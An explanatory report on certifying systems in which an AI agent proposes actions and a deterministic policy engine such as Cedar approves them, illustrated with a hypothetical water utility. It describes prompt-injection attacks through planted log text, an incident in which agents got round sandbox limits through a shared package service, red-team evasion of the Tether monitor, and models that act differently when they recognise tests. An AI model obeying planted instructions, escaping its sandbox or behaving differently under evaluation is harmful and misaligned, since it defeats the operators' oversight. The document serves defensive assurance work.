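# Certifying and Accrediting Systems That Combine AI with Deterministic Policy Checks

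## What is a hybrid decision chain, and what do certification and accreditation mean?

A hybrid decision chain is a computer system in which a learned component proposes actions and a deterministic policy check decides whether each one goes ahead. The learned component gets its behaviour from training, and today it is usually an agent, meaning a large language model that can operate software tools. The policy check is ordinary software that compares each proposal with written rules and always gives the same answer for the same input. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, use the broader term "hybrid systems" for any combination of large language models and conventional software. They expected these systems to become more common and to bring new security problems.

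The design has since become common. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence for language-model agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a defence. Its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks them against rules in Cedar, a policy language. People also want to use such chains in network defence. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) report that security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, are starting to hand detection and containment to agents. They warn that a mistaken high-impact response can disrupt critical services. People who depend on those services might reasonably ask for the chain to be certified before it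 is used. As of December 2026, no established scheme certifies such a chain as a whole.

### One action, from alert to log

A hypothetical water utility uses an AI agent to defend its network. The agent can take four actions: open a ticket, block an outside address, disable an account or disconnect a workstation from the network. A policy engine, which is software that evaluates requests against rules, checks every action the agent proposes. One rule requires human approval before any workstation that runs the pumps is taken offline. At two in the morning, a workstation called WS-14 starts contacting an unfamiliar outside address once a minute.

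| Step | What happens | Learned or deterministic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | A detector flags the regular contact with the outside address | Could be either: a fixed rule or a trained classifier |
| Proposal | The agent reads the logs, finds signs of malware and proposes to isolate the workstation | Learned |
| Structured request | The agent fills in a fixed form (action: isolate; target: WS-14; reason), and a parser rejects anything that does not fit | Learned content, deterministic format check |
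| Policy evaluation | The policy engine looks up WS-14 in the asset list, where it appears as a pump workstation, and returns "needs approval" | Deterministic |
| Enforcement | The enforcement point holds the command until the duty operator approves it | Deterministic, apart from the operator's judgement |
| Effect | The network switch closes the port that WS-14 uses | Deterministic, though equipment can fail |
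| Log | The system records the request, the answer, the approval and the result | Deterministic |

The policy engine only returns an answer, and the enforcement point uses that answer to stop the command or let it through. In the design of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a monitor sends each proposed action to the policy engine as a query, releases the action to the tool if the answer is "allow", and never releases it if the answer is "deny". Even a flawless engine can't stop a command that reaches the network switch by a route that skips the monitor, so the two parts need separate evidence.

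Permitting an action also doesn't guarantee that it takes effect. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, counts a permitted attempt against the agent's quota even when the tool fails afterwards and nobody knows the outcome. At the water utility, if the log recorded only "isolation approved", the morning shift could believe that WS-14 was offline when the switch had never responded.

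*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a working system close to the example, which connects language-model agents to a network-blocking tool in a cyber testbed. It was tested in 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware campaign. The agent can query the logs freely within a budget, but must finish with a report in a fixed format. Ordinary code then checks that the report has the required fields and names an action on the agent's list. Thirteen trials ended in a valid block, 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, and the attack got no further than one machine. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. In one of those five, the model misjudged the attack and reported that it could not confirm malware. In the other four, the final answer contained no report. In one of these, the model had produced eight well-formed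 reports earlier but left the report out of its last message. The parser still rejected that message, because acting on an earlier report risks acting on evidence that the agent has since dropped. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models in the trials, produced a valid block every time.

The learned component can make distinctions that a fixed rule about an address cannot. In one trial, a single outside address carried harmless monitoring traffic on one port and the attacker's signal on another. A fixed rule about that address would have either cut off the monitoring or missed the attack, but the agent told the two apart by program and port.

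Such a chain can fail through a false permit, where it carries out an action it should have refused, or a false block, where it refuses an action the defence needed. All 18 trials were attacks, so the four rejected answers count as false blocks. Barbieri and colleagues ran no trials without an attack, so the results give no estimate of how often the agent would block a harmless service in normal operation. For a water utility, this missing estimate matters more than the 13 successes.

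Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) explains that a defender must weigh the damage an agent's action may do to a friendly computer against the losses if the agent does nothing. Deterministic checks lean towards refusal, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) acknowledges that agents constrained by them are worse at completing tasks than agents with probabilistic defences. The usual solution is to ask a human for approval, but this is harder in the middle of the night.

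### The reference monitor

The idea behind the design dates from 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Its main worry was a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's solution, the reference monitor. It checks each access a program attempts against a list of what the user may do, so the program itself can remain untrusted. The reference monitor must meet three requirements, each of which applies to a different part of a modern hybrid decision chain.

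The policy check must always run. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, and the enforcement point has to meet it. At the utility, this means that the agent can reach the switches, the firewall and the account directory only through that point, and that it holds no passwords of its own. AWS describes its enforcement as applying to all tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", which leaves the customer to close every other route. Closing them all is harder than it sounds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. The sandbox restricted the agents' direct connections to the internet, but a shared service for fetching software packages could still make outside requests, and the agents got it to make requests on their behalf.

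The policy check must be tamper-proof, including its rules, its engine, the means of approval and any data the rules consult. In *Agenra*, the agent may request an action but may not change the policy, register trusted values or issue approvals. In the water utility's chain, a designer might forget to protect the asset list. If the agent can edit that list, it can avoid the approval rule by relabelling WS-14 as an office machine.

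A reference monitor must be small enough to analyze and test completely. In the study's second volume, Anderson equates this with being capable of proof. The policy engine and its rules can aim to meet this requirement, but a language model cannot. The panel rejected a Honeywell operating system of the day as a reference monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check. A modern model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a specification to check them against. The same requirement counts against using a second language model to judge the first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that such a judge offers no precise contract to verify and remains open to inputs that exploit gaps in its reasoning.

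If nobody can establish that the check works correctly and always runs, Anderson concluded, there is "no basis for certifying" the system.

The concept has limits, and the 1972 study listed several. It assumes that the system can identify its users, that someone has locked the computer room and protected the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Agents add other limits. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, as *Agenra* points out, and a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. Suppose the utility installs a new pump workstation and forgets to enter it in the asset list. When the agent proposes to isolate the workstation, the engine finds no reason to ask a human and issues a false permit, although every deterministic part is working as designed. The switch then closes the port, and the pumps lose their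 controls.

### Faults and opponents

Safety engineering, the discipline behind certificates for aircraft and industrial machinery, deals with random and systematic faults that nobody triggers on purpose. A random fault, such as a relay wearing out, occurs at a rate engineers can measure. A systematic fault is a mistake in design or manufacture, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur.

Security engineers assume an opponent who chooses the inputs. According to Anderson, the computer designers of the 1960s instead assumed a benign environment in which any violation was an accident, and they built controls to contain accidents. Those controls gave limited protection against mistakes and almost none against deliberate attack.

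The difference matters for a learned component. Suppose the utility's agent misjudges one alert in 10,000 in testing and handles 200 alerts a day. If the errors are random, it will make about one every fifty days, mostly on less important machines. But an attacker who finds wording that triggers the error can cause it on every attempt, on a machine of their choice. The measured rate doesn't apply to these attempts because the attacker's alerts are chosen to cause the error, unlike the alerts in the test.

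The same problem affects redundancy. Two detectors that each miss one fault in a thousand will together miss one in a million if their misses are independent, but an opponent can look for inputs that beat both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that researchers tuned separately against a model and its guard, and that together got past both.

Attackers usually target language-model agents through prompt injection, which means planting text in what an agent reads to change what it does. A defending agent is exposed to this because it reads logs, and attackers write part of what goes into them. For example, an attacker might try to log in to the water utility with a "username" that is really a sentence saying the night engineer's account is compromised and must be disabled at once. If the agent believes it, it sends a well-formed request to disable the account. The engine allows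 the request because the rules require approval only for pump workstations. The only person on shift who could approve an isolation then no longer has an account. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that a crafted log line could mislead their agents too, though they did not test this. Their defence is that a misled agent can still request only the actions on its list.

That is a real defence, and it makes the deterministic half worth having. A persuasive paragraph in a log may change what the agent proposes, but it doesn't affect the engine's decision on a request that names a pump workstation, because the engine never reads the paragraph.

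### Certificates and decisions

"Certification" and "accreditation" each have several official meanings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not certify anyone. It defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It defines accreditation as formal recognition by an accreditation body that a certification body works to international standards.

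In US government practice, accreditation has another meaning. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a senior official's decision to let an information system operate and to accept the risk explicitly. Certification is the work that comes before that decision. The first sense in NIST's *certification* entry is a comprehensive assessment of a system's security controls in support of accreditation. The government has since moved away from both terms, and one aim of CNSS's *National Information Assurance Glossary* (2010), which serves US national security systems, was to accommodate that change. The official's decision is now called authorization to operate, and NIST's entry for that term defines it in nearly the same words that used to define accreditation. This sense of accreditation matters most for autonomous defence, because somebody has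 to accept the risk that the agent stops the pumps.

"Authorization" also has two meanings. NIST uses the term both for granting access privileges to a user or program and for an official's decision about a whole system. The water utility needs both kinds. Its policy engine authorizes individual requests in a fraction of a second, and a responsible manager authorizes the chain to run at all.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, allows almost anything to be assessed, including a product, an installed system, a process, a person or an organisation. A product certificate might cover one version of the policy engine as the vendor ships it. A system certificate would cover the chain as installed at the utility, with that utility's rules, asset list and network. ATIS's *certification* entry, in a telecommunications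 glossary, records a British practice in which a product must meet its own security claims, while a system must meet the security requirement set for it. Anderson's panel wanted something similar in 1972, with proof that the general model is secure and then a new certification for every system built on it.

A certificate for a management process relates less directly to the system itself. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) names ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, among the familiar examples. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that an organisation runs a systematic process for managing its information security. A vendor can hold one, and truthfully advertise it, even if no outsider has examined whether its agent isolates the right workstation. The assessor's independence also matters. ISO/IEC reserves the term "third party" for an assessor who is independent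 of the provider and has no interest as a user in the object being assessed, so neither the vendor nor the utility qualifies.

An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence an assessor requires, based on how bad a failure would be. A chain that could only open tickets would need little evidence, because a mistaken ticket wastes a few minutes, but one that can isolate a pump workstation needs far more.

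An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The water utility's case might start from the claim that the agent never takes a pump workstation offline without human approval. That claim depends on narrower ones: that every route to the switches passes the enforcement point, that the rule is correctly written, that the asset list is complete, and that nobody can forge an approval. A mathematical proof might establish that the rule is correctly written, but somebody has to walk round the plant to check that the asset list is complete.

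In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) described autonomous software agents that would fight enemy malware inside military vehicles and networks, often with no human in contact. Although they did not expect daily military use for at least 10 to 15 years, they already listed the agents' "engineering and certification" among twelve research challenges and wrote that certification "will be complex". They also called for systematic testing in simulation, possibly at the full scale of the defended networks. The agents had to keep learning in the field because enemy malware would keep changing, so an agent might behave differently months after an assessor examined it.

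## What can be proved about the policy engine and its rules?

More can be proved about the policy engine than about any other part of the chain, but "the policy check works" combines three claims: that the engine evaluates its rules correctly, that the rules have the properties the utility needs, and that they match what the utility's managers meant when they wrote the policy. An engine can correctly evaluate rules that let the agent isolate a pump workstation without approval, and rules that prevent this can still differ from what the managers meant. Proof can establish most of the first claim and fully establish many properties of the rules, but only people can judge the third.

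### The engine

Cedar is the language behind AWS's AgentCore gateway. AWS publishes it as open source, together with the proofs and tests for the engine that evaluates it. In Cedar, the utility's approval rule could take two statements:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"defender", action == Action::"isolate", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"isolate", resource)
when { resource.runsPumps && !context.approved };
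```

The permit rule lets the agent isolate any workstation. The forbid rule blocks isolating a workstation that runs pumps, unless the request carries a human's approval. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the "needs approval" result in the earlier example becomes a denial. The enforcement point sends the denied request to the duty operator and, if the operator agrees, resubmits it with `approved` set to true. The agent must have no way to set that field itself.

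The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Otherwise, it denies the request.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how AWS checked that the engine behaves this way. AWS wrote the engine twice. One version is a short, readable model in Lean, a programming language whose checker can verify mathematical proofs about programs. The other is the production engine, written in the mainstream language Rust. The model is about a tenth as long as the production code, and it can be run on the same requests.

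The team proved seven properties of the model. One is that the engine denies a request if any forbid rule matches, whatever the permit rules are. Others are that the engine denies a request when no permit rule matches, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that evaluation always finishes.

The hardest proof concerned errors in evaluating rules. If a Cedar rule reads a field that doesn't exist, the rule fails and the engine ignores it, which is dangerous for a forbid rule. For example, if the record for WS-14 has no `runsPumps` field, the engine ignores the forbid rule, the permit rule still matches, and the agent cuts off the pumps' controls. To prevent this, Cedar has a validator that checks the rules against a schema, which declares the fields each kind of object must have. The team proved that a rule the validator accepts never fails in this way, provided the requests and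 data fit the schema. The validator is optional, so an assessor would have to confirm that the utility has turned it on.

These proofs are about the model, but customers run the Rust code. To check whether the two agree, AWS generates millions of random combinations of rules, data and requests every day and compares the outputs. Some production code, including the parser that reads the rules, has no model. The team tests general properties of that code instead, such as that printing a rule and reading it back should give the same rule.

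| Method | Bugs found | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempting the proofs | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing the model with production code | 10 | Production code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, and the model didn't |
| Testing properties of production code | 11 | The parser misread some text patterns |

The octal bug could make a rule about one network apply to another. Software that accepts octal may read the address 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, while other software reads it as 10.0.0.1.

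Shah's poster about the same project, *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, reports that testing found 25 bugs and failed proofs found 4. The full paper lists 21 bugs from testing and a total of 25 from both methods, so the poster probably gives the total as the testing figure by mistake.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was in the production version of `in`, the operator that checks whether something belongs to a group, and no test input triggered it. The parser also accepted some malformed rules, which the tests missed because they generated only well-formed ones. The customer therefore has a proved model and heavily tested code, and most of the remaining doubt is about the parts that no model covers.

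Amazon has also tried to prove the running code itself correct. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes a new authorization engine that Amazon's engineers wrote in Dafny, a language built for verification, and then translated into Java. They still compared its behaviour with 10¹⁵ production samples to check that the specification matched what the system did. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against generating Cedar's production code from Lean, mainly because engineers would struggle to debug the result.

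Nearly all the evidence about Cedar comes from AWS, which sells a product built on it. This matters less for the proofs, because anyone can download them and have Lean recheck them in about three minutes, though a careful assessor would also read the theorems to see exactly what has been proved. Claims about process are harder to confirm from outside. According to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date, and an assessor would want to see records of that.

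### A property of the rules

A correct engine will still apply a bad rule. The utility could look for bad rules by testing sample requests, but it would learn only about those samples. A solver can cover all possible requests at once. It takes a logical formula with unknowns and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, presents a verified way of turning Cedar rules into such formulas. Take the property that the engine never allows the agent to isolate a pump workstation without approval. For a request to isolate a workstation, three facts matter:

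- G: the request comes from the defence agent.
- P: the workstation runs pumps.
- H: a human has approved.

The permit rule matches when G is true. The forbid rule matches when P is true and H is false, written P ∧ ¬H. The engine allows the request when the permit rule matches and the forbid rule doesn't, which is G ∧ ¬(P ∧ ¬H). A violation would be an allowed request for which P ∧ ¬H holds, so the solver gets this formula:

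```
G ∧ ¬(P ∧ ¬H) ∧ (P ∧ ¬H)
```

The last two parts contradict each other, so no values can make the whole formula true. The property therefore holds for every possible request and every asset list that fits the schema, including lists with workstations that the utility hasn't bought yet.

Now suppose that, after a slow response one night, somebody adds an exception to the forbid rule: `unless { context.severity == "critical" }`. Write C for "the alert is critical". The forbid rule now matches only when P ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬C, and the formula becomes:

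```
G ∧ ¬(P ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬C) ∧ (P ∧ ¬H)
```

This one has a solution, with G, P and C true and H false. The solver has found a request from the agent to isolate a pump workstation, without approval, during a critical alert. If the agent fills in the severity itself, this seemingly minor exception for speed lets it skip the approval by rating an alert as critical, and an attacker who can influence the agent through the logs can try to make it do so.

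Real formulas also have to represent the asset list and its groups, and such tools tend to go wrong here. A solver may produce impossible data, such as a group that contains itself. SymCert adds constraints against this and repairs the solver's answer into a request that could occur. Torlak proved in Lean that if the analysis reports no violation, no violating request exists, and that every violation it reports is real. Both theorems assume that the solver works correctly, which nobody proved. They also assume that the data fits the schema, but an entry can fit the schema and still be wrong.

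The framework took 505 hours of proof work, but Torlak then modelled and proved five new checks in a single working day. One of them, which establishes that no request passes both of two rule sets, would cover the pump property. The utility would compare its own rules with a second set that permits only unapproved pump isolations. In trials on eight example applications, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found likely mistakes in three of the applications. The service that AWS runs is a Rust translation of this work. Here too, the link between proof and product is testing, which AWS does every day by checking the translation against the Lean version.

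According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AgentCore's customers get a version of this analysis, which detects rules that can never match, rules that always match, and rules that cancel each other out. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires a customer to be both gold and platinum because someone wrote "and" instead of "or". AWS can look for such rules without knowing the customer's business because they are mistakes in any organisation, but only the utility can supply the property about pumps.

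The utility would also need to prove that the rules allow legitimate actions, because a rule set that denies everything would never isolate a pump workstation without approval but would be useless.

### Sequences of permitted actions

Cedar evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones. The utility's agent might read a file of pump-controller passwords while investigating an alert, and later open a ticket that an outside contractor can see. Each action is reasonable on its own, but together they can leak the passwords.

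*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google and Google DeepMind, deals with this by giving the policy engine a memory. It keeps a label for every file, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and another for the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has seen so far. Actions update the labels. For example, if the agent copies a Sensitive file over a Public report, the report becomes Sensitive, and Tether then refuses the same upload command it would have allowed before the copy.

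Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean, which lets them prove things about sequences of any length. Their method is induction. To prove that a bad state can never arise, they show that the starting state isn't bad, and that no permitted action leads from a good state to a bad one. One of their properties is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, assuming that none is there at the start. The core of the argument runs as follows:

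1. At the start, the context's label is Sensitive or lower.
2. Tether recognises eleven kinds of action. Only two of them change the context's label: reading a file, and receiving data from the network.
3. The rules permit those two only when the data is Sensitive or lower. Combining two labels that are both Sensitive or lower gives a label that is also Sensitive or lower.
4. The other nine kinds of action leave the context's label alone. So the label stays at Sensitive or lower after one action, after two, and after any number.

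The researchers proved seven properties like this for a policy of 24 rules. A language model wrote the proofs, but its unreliability does no harm here because Lean rejects any faulty proof.

The theorems are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", but agents run shell commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, traces the system calls it makes, and infers the abstract actions from them. This inference has not been proved correct, so the Tether team tested it with attacks. An agent instructed to evade an early version succeeded 40% of the time, partly because the tracing missed one way of linking files. After two rounds of fixes, the agent's success rate was zero.

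On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. A language-model monitor given the same rules as text caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs. However, the team had refined Tether's policy by testing drafts on traces from the benchmarks, so the final test was not entirely fresh. The scope also left out background processes and databases, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. By the researchers' count, no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because doing so requires understanding content. For example, an agent that plants a flaw in a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about where data may go.

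### What the organisation meant

A complete proof shows that the two Cedar rules never let the agent isolate a pump workstation without approval. But the agent is allowed to disable accounts without approval, and if the pump software logs in through a service account, disabling that account would also stop the pumps. The managers wanted the agent to ask before doing anything that would stop the pumps, but the rule covers only one way of stopping them.

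According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the formal rules match the written policy only if both lead to the same decision in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the written policy is ambiguous and any automated judge of its meaning can be wrong. More proof doesn't remove the difficulty, because a proof only connects one formal statement to another. If the utility turns "don't stop the pumps" into a second formal statement and proves that the rules satisfy it, a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it captures what the managers meant.

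Language models have made this more pressing, because they can now turn pages of written policy into rules faster than people can review them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), from the company Corners, measured how often such rules are defective. It has a language model match each sentence of a policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should govern. It does this five times and keeps the majority answer. Ordinary code then looks for rules that cannot work. It found such defects in 37% of the rules extracted from an airline's customer-service policy and 13% of those from a retailer's. For example, one sentence told the agent to authenticate users before doing anything else, and the resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication.

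Structural checks can't catch a rule that works perfectly but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well. Replaying records would also be a good test for the utility, as long as they include the situation in question, but they may contain no example of a pump workstation under attack.

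With the surviving rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's state-changing actions, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. To avoid circularity, the researchers measured violations with a separate checker, whose rules they wrote by hand. Writing those rules also required interpreting the policy. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the checker required a separate confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover a list of changes, the airline agent's original violation rate is 36.8%, not 66.3%. A strong language model reviewed 159 actions and disagreed with the checker on 77. In 30 of those cases the model made factual errors, but in 43 the disagreement came from different interpretations of the policy.

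Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, try to settle what the requirements mean before anyone writes the policy. Their system breaks the written requirements into small statements and shows a reviewer each one in plain English, beside its source sentence, for approval. From the approved statements it calculates "floors", requests that the final policy must allow, and "ceilings", limits on what it may allow. At the utility, a floor might be that the agent can isolate an ordinary office workstation, and a ceiling that it can isolate a pump workstation only with approval. A language model then drafts the policy, and Cedar's solver-based tools check the draft and return it for revision until it meets every floor and stays within every ceiling. The floors prevent a policy that denies everything from passing.

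In 178 of 200 test cases with a reference policy, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. The same language model alone matched the reference in 132. In a second test, AutoCedar could express 270 of 316 requests drawn from real requirements documents and decided 268 of those correctly. The model alone could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

The tools can fail to detect the remaining errors. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who lets "band members" download her new album. If the schema only records "band member" as a user's role, a member of any band can download it. They point out that no later check can reveal this error, because every later check uses the same schema. The reviewer therefore has to catch it. In AutoCedar the reviewer may be another language model, which is convenient, but a certifier would probably want a named person to approve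 the statements about pumps.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a similar system from their company, Sondera, which sells agent security. One language model turns policy text into Cedar rules, Cedar's tools reject drafts with errors or contradictions, and a second language model judges whether the rules reflect the text. They tried the system on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed runs in which those 23 rules were already in force, and the new rules blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs and 167 of 300 ordinary ones.

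Mondl and colleagues present the high block rates as evidence of better coverage. They may be right, but overly strict rules would produce the same numbers. The rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The study measured coverage but did not test whether agents could still do useful work. The researchers warn that developers tend to switch the protection off when the rules are too narrow.

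AWS also offers this kind of translation in AgentCore. It claims that combining a language model with its analysis significantly improves the accuracy of the rules, but gives no figures. It also tells customers that they need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The analysis can provide certainty about the rules as written, but not about whether those rules match what the customer intended.

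### What strict checking costs

How much strict rules reduce task completion depends heavily on the work. In the NOMOS experiments, the airline agent completed 39.2% of its tasks without the rules and 47.6% with them, while the retail agent completed 52.4% without them and 50.2% with them, though both differences could be chance. The rules did little to reduce completion here because an improper cancellation already counts as a failed task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly.

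The results were different on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which office and banking assistants face prompt injection. With no attack, the rules lowered task completion from 79.2% to 70.8% on the banking tasks and by up to 76 percentage points on other tasks. Yu and colleagues trace nearly all of this to whether the legitimate task involves acting on something the agent found by reading. For example, a customer may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in the file, where an attacker could have planted it, so the rules block the payment even if the number is genuine.

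In network defense, nearly every outside address that the utility's agent might block comes from a log whose contents attackers can influence. So a rule that let the agent act only on targets a human had named would make it safe but almost useless.

The alternative is to let a human approve the doubtful cases. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, written mostly by Microsoft researchers, measures how many approvals that takes. Earlier deterministic defences had reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The paper argues that this comparison was unfair, because the undefended agents would need a human to approve every consequential action to be used safely. An ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals over the benchmark, on average. Adding a policy check, so that the agent asked only about actions the policy couldn't clear, reduced this to 32.4 without lowering task completion.

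Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, goes further by telling the language model the rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask a human to vouch for a document once, instead of asking for approval of each of ten actions based on it. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals, while FIDES, an earlier system with the same security policies, completed 75.7% with 36.8 approvals. With the o3-mini model and no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

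Vouching for a whole document would suit the utility badly, because an operator should not declare a log full of an attacker's text trustworthy. The remaining option is to approve individual actions. But the approval counts are based on the assumption that a human would approve every request in a successful task, and the experiments didn't test whether people would notice a bad one. The researchers warn of confirmation fatigue, where people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. An operator who has approved thirty harmless isolations this month may approve the one for WS-14 without checking what it runs.

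## How much can testing and analysis show about the learned component?

An operator who approves requests without reading them adds little protection, so it matters how often the agent proposes something wrong. Most of the evidence comes from tests, because there is no specification to check a language model against. Good tests can support a modest claim about ordinary alerts, but they provide much weaker evidence about alerts that an attacker has written.

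### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose the agent handles n test alerts without a single wrong proposal. Call its true error rate per alert p. If the alerts are independent of each other, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as p grows. To get an upper bound on p, the tester looks for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
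n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n error-free trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

To claim a rate of wrong proposals below one in 1,000, the utility needs 3,000 trials without one, and to claim a rate below one in a million, it needs 3 million. At 200 alerts a day, the first rate allows a wrong proposal every five days and the second allows one about every 14 years. Testing on live alerts would take 15 days for the first claim and 41 years for the second. In simulation, at a minute per trial, roughly what Barbieri and colleagues measured, a thousand copies of the agent would finish 3 million trials in about two days.

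Producing 3 million different alerts that resemble the utility's own, and deciding the right answer to each, is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Running one alert a thousand times shows how consistently the agent handles that alert, but it doesn't count as a thousand trials. A single mistake raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if the developer then fixes the mistake, the count starts again from zero because the fixed agent is a different agent. If all 18 of Barbieri and colleagues' trials had ended in a valid block, they would have supported only the claim that the agent fails less than 15% of the time.

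### The rates demanded of life-critical software

Aviation requires far lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a typical requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years.

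The two NASA researchers also considered ways around this. Testers usually fix bugs as they find them, so one option is to extrapolate from the resulting improvement. For one program in their data, the trend implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Developers can also write several versions of a program and have them vote on the output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the voting system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in a given hour. If they aren't, the chance could be as high as 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. If the utility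 took the majority answer from three language models, it would likewise not know whether their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.32 years. The utility's agent is also slow, receiving an alert about every seven minutes, but each of its tests takes a minute. At that speed, testing a single copy to the aviation figure would take roughly 160,000 years.

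That figure is probably the wrong target for an agent that mostly opens tickets, but it does mean that a certifier should be suspicious of any very small failure rate attributed to testing. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

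### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n bound only holds if future alerts resemble the test alerts, so, like any measured rate, it doesn't cover alerts that an attacker has chosen. The formula for p shows why. Write D(x) for how often alert x turns up, and f(x) for the chance that the agent mishandles it. Then:

```
p = sum over all alerts x of D(x) × f(x)
```

A sentence that has never appeared in an ordinary log has D(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to p however badly the agent handles it. The agent can complete three million trials without a failure and still be fooled by such a sentence every time.

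Even without an attacker, a model may behave differently in tests than in use, because it may recognise a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, these signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made. The audits weren't security trials, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. A certifier would want to know that before treating a trial as a sample of normal work.

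In January 2025, the US government measured how an input chosen by an attacker affects an agent. It used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark from ETH Zurich that researchers also used to measure how much strict rules reduce an agent's usefulness. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the chat service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent reads something containing a planted instruction while working on a legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

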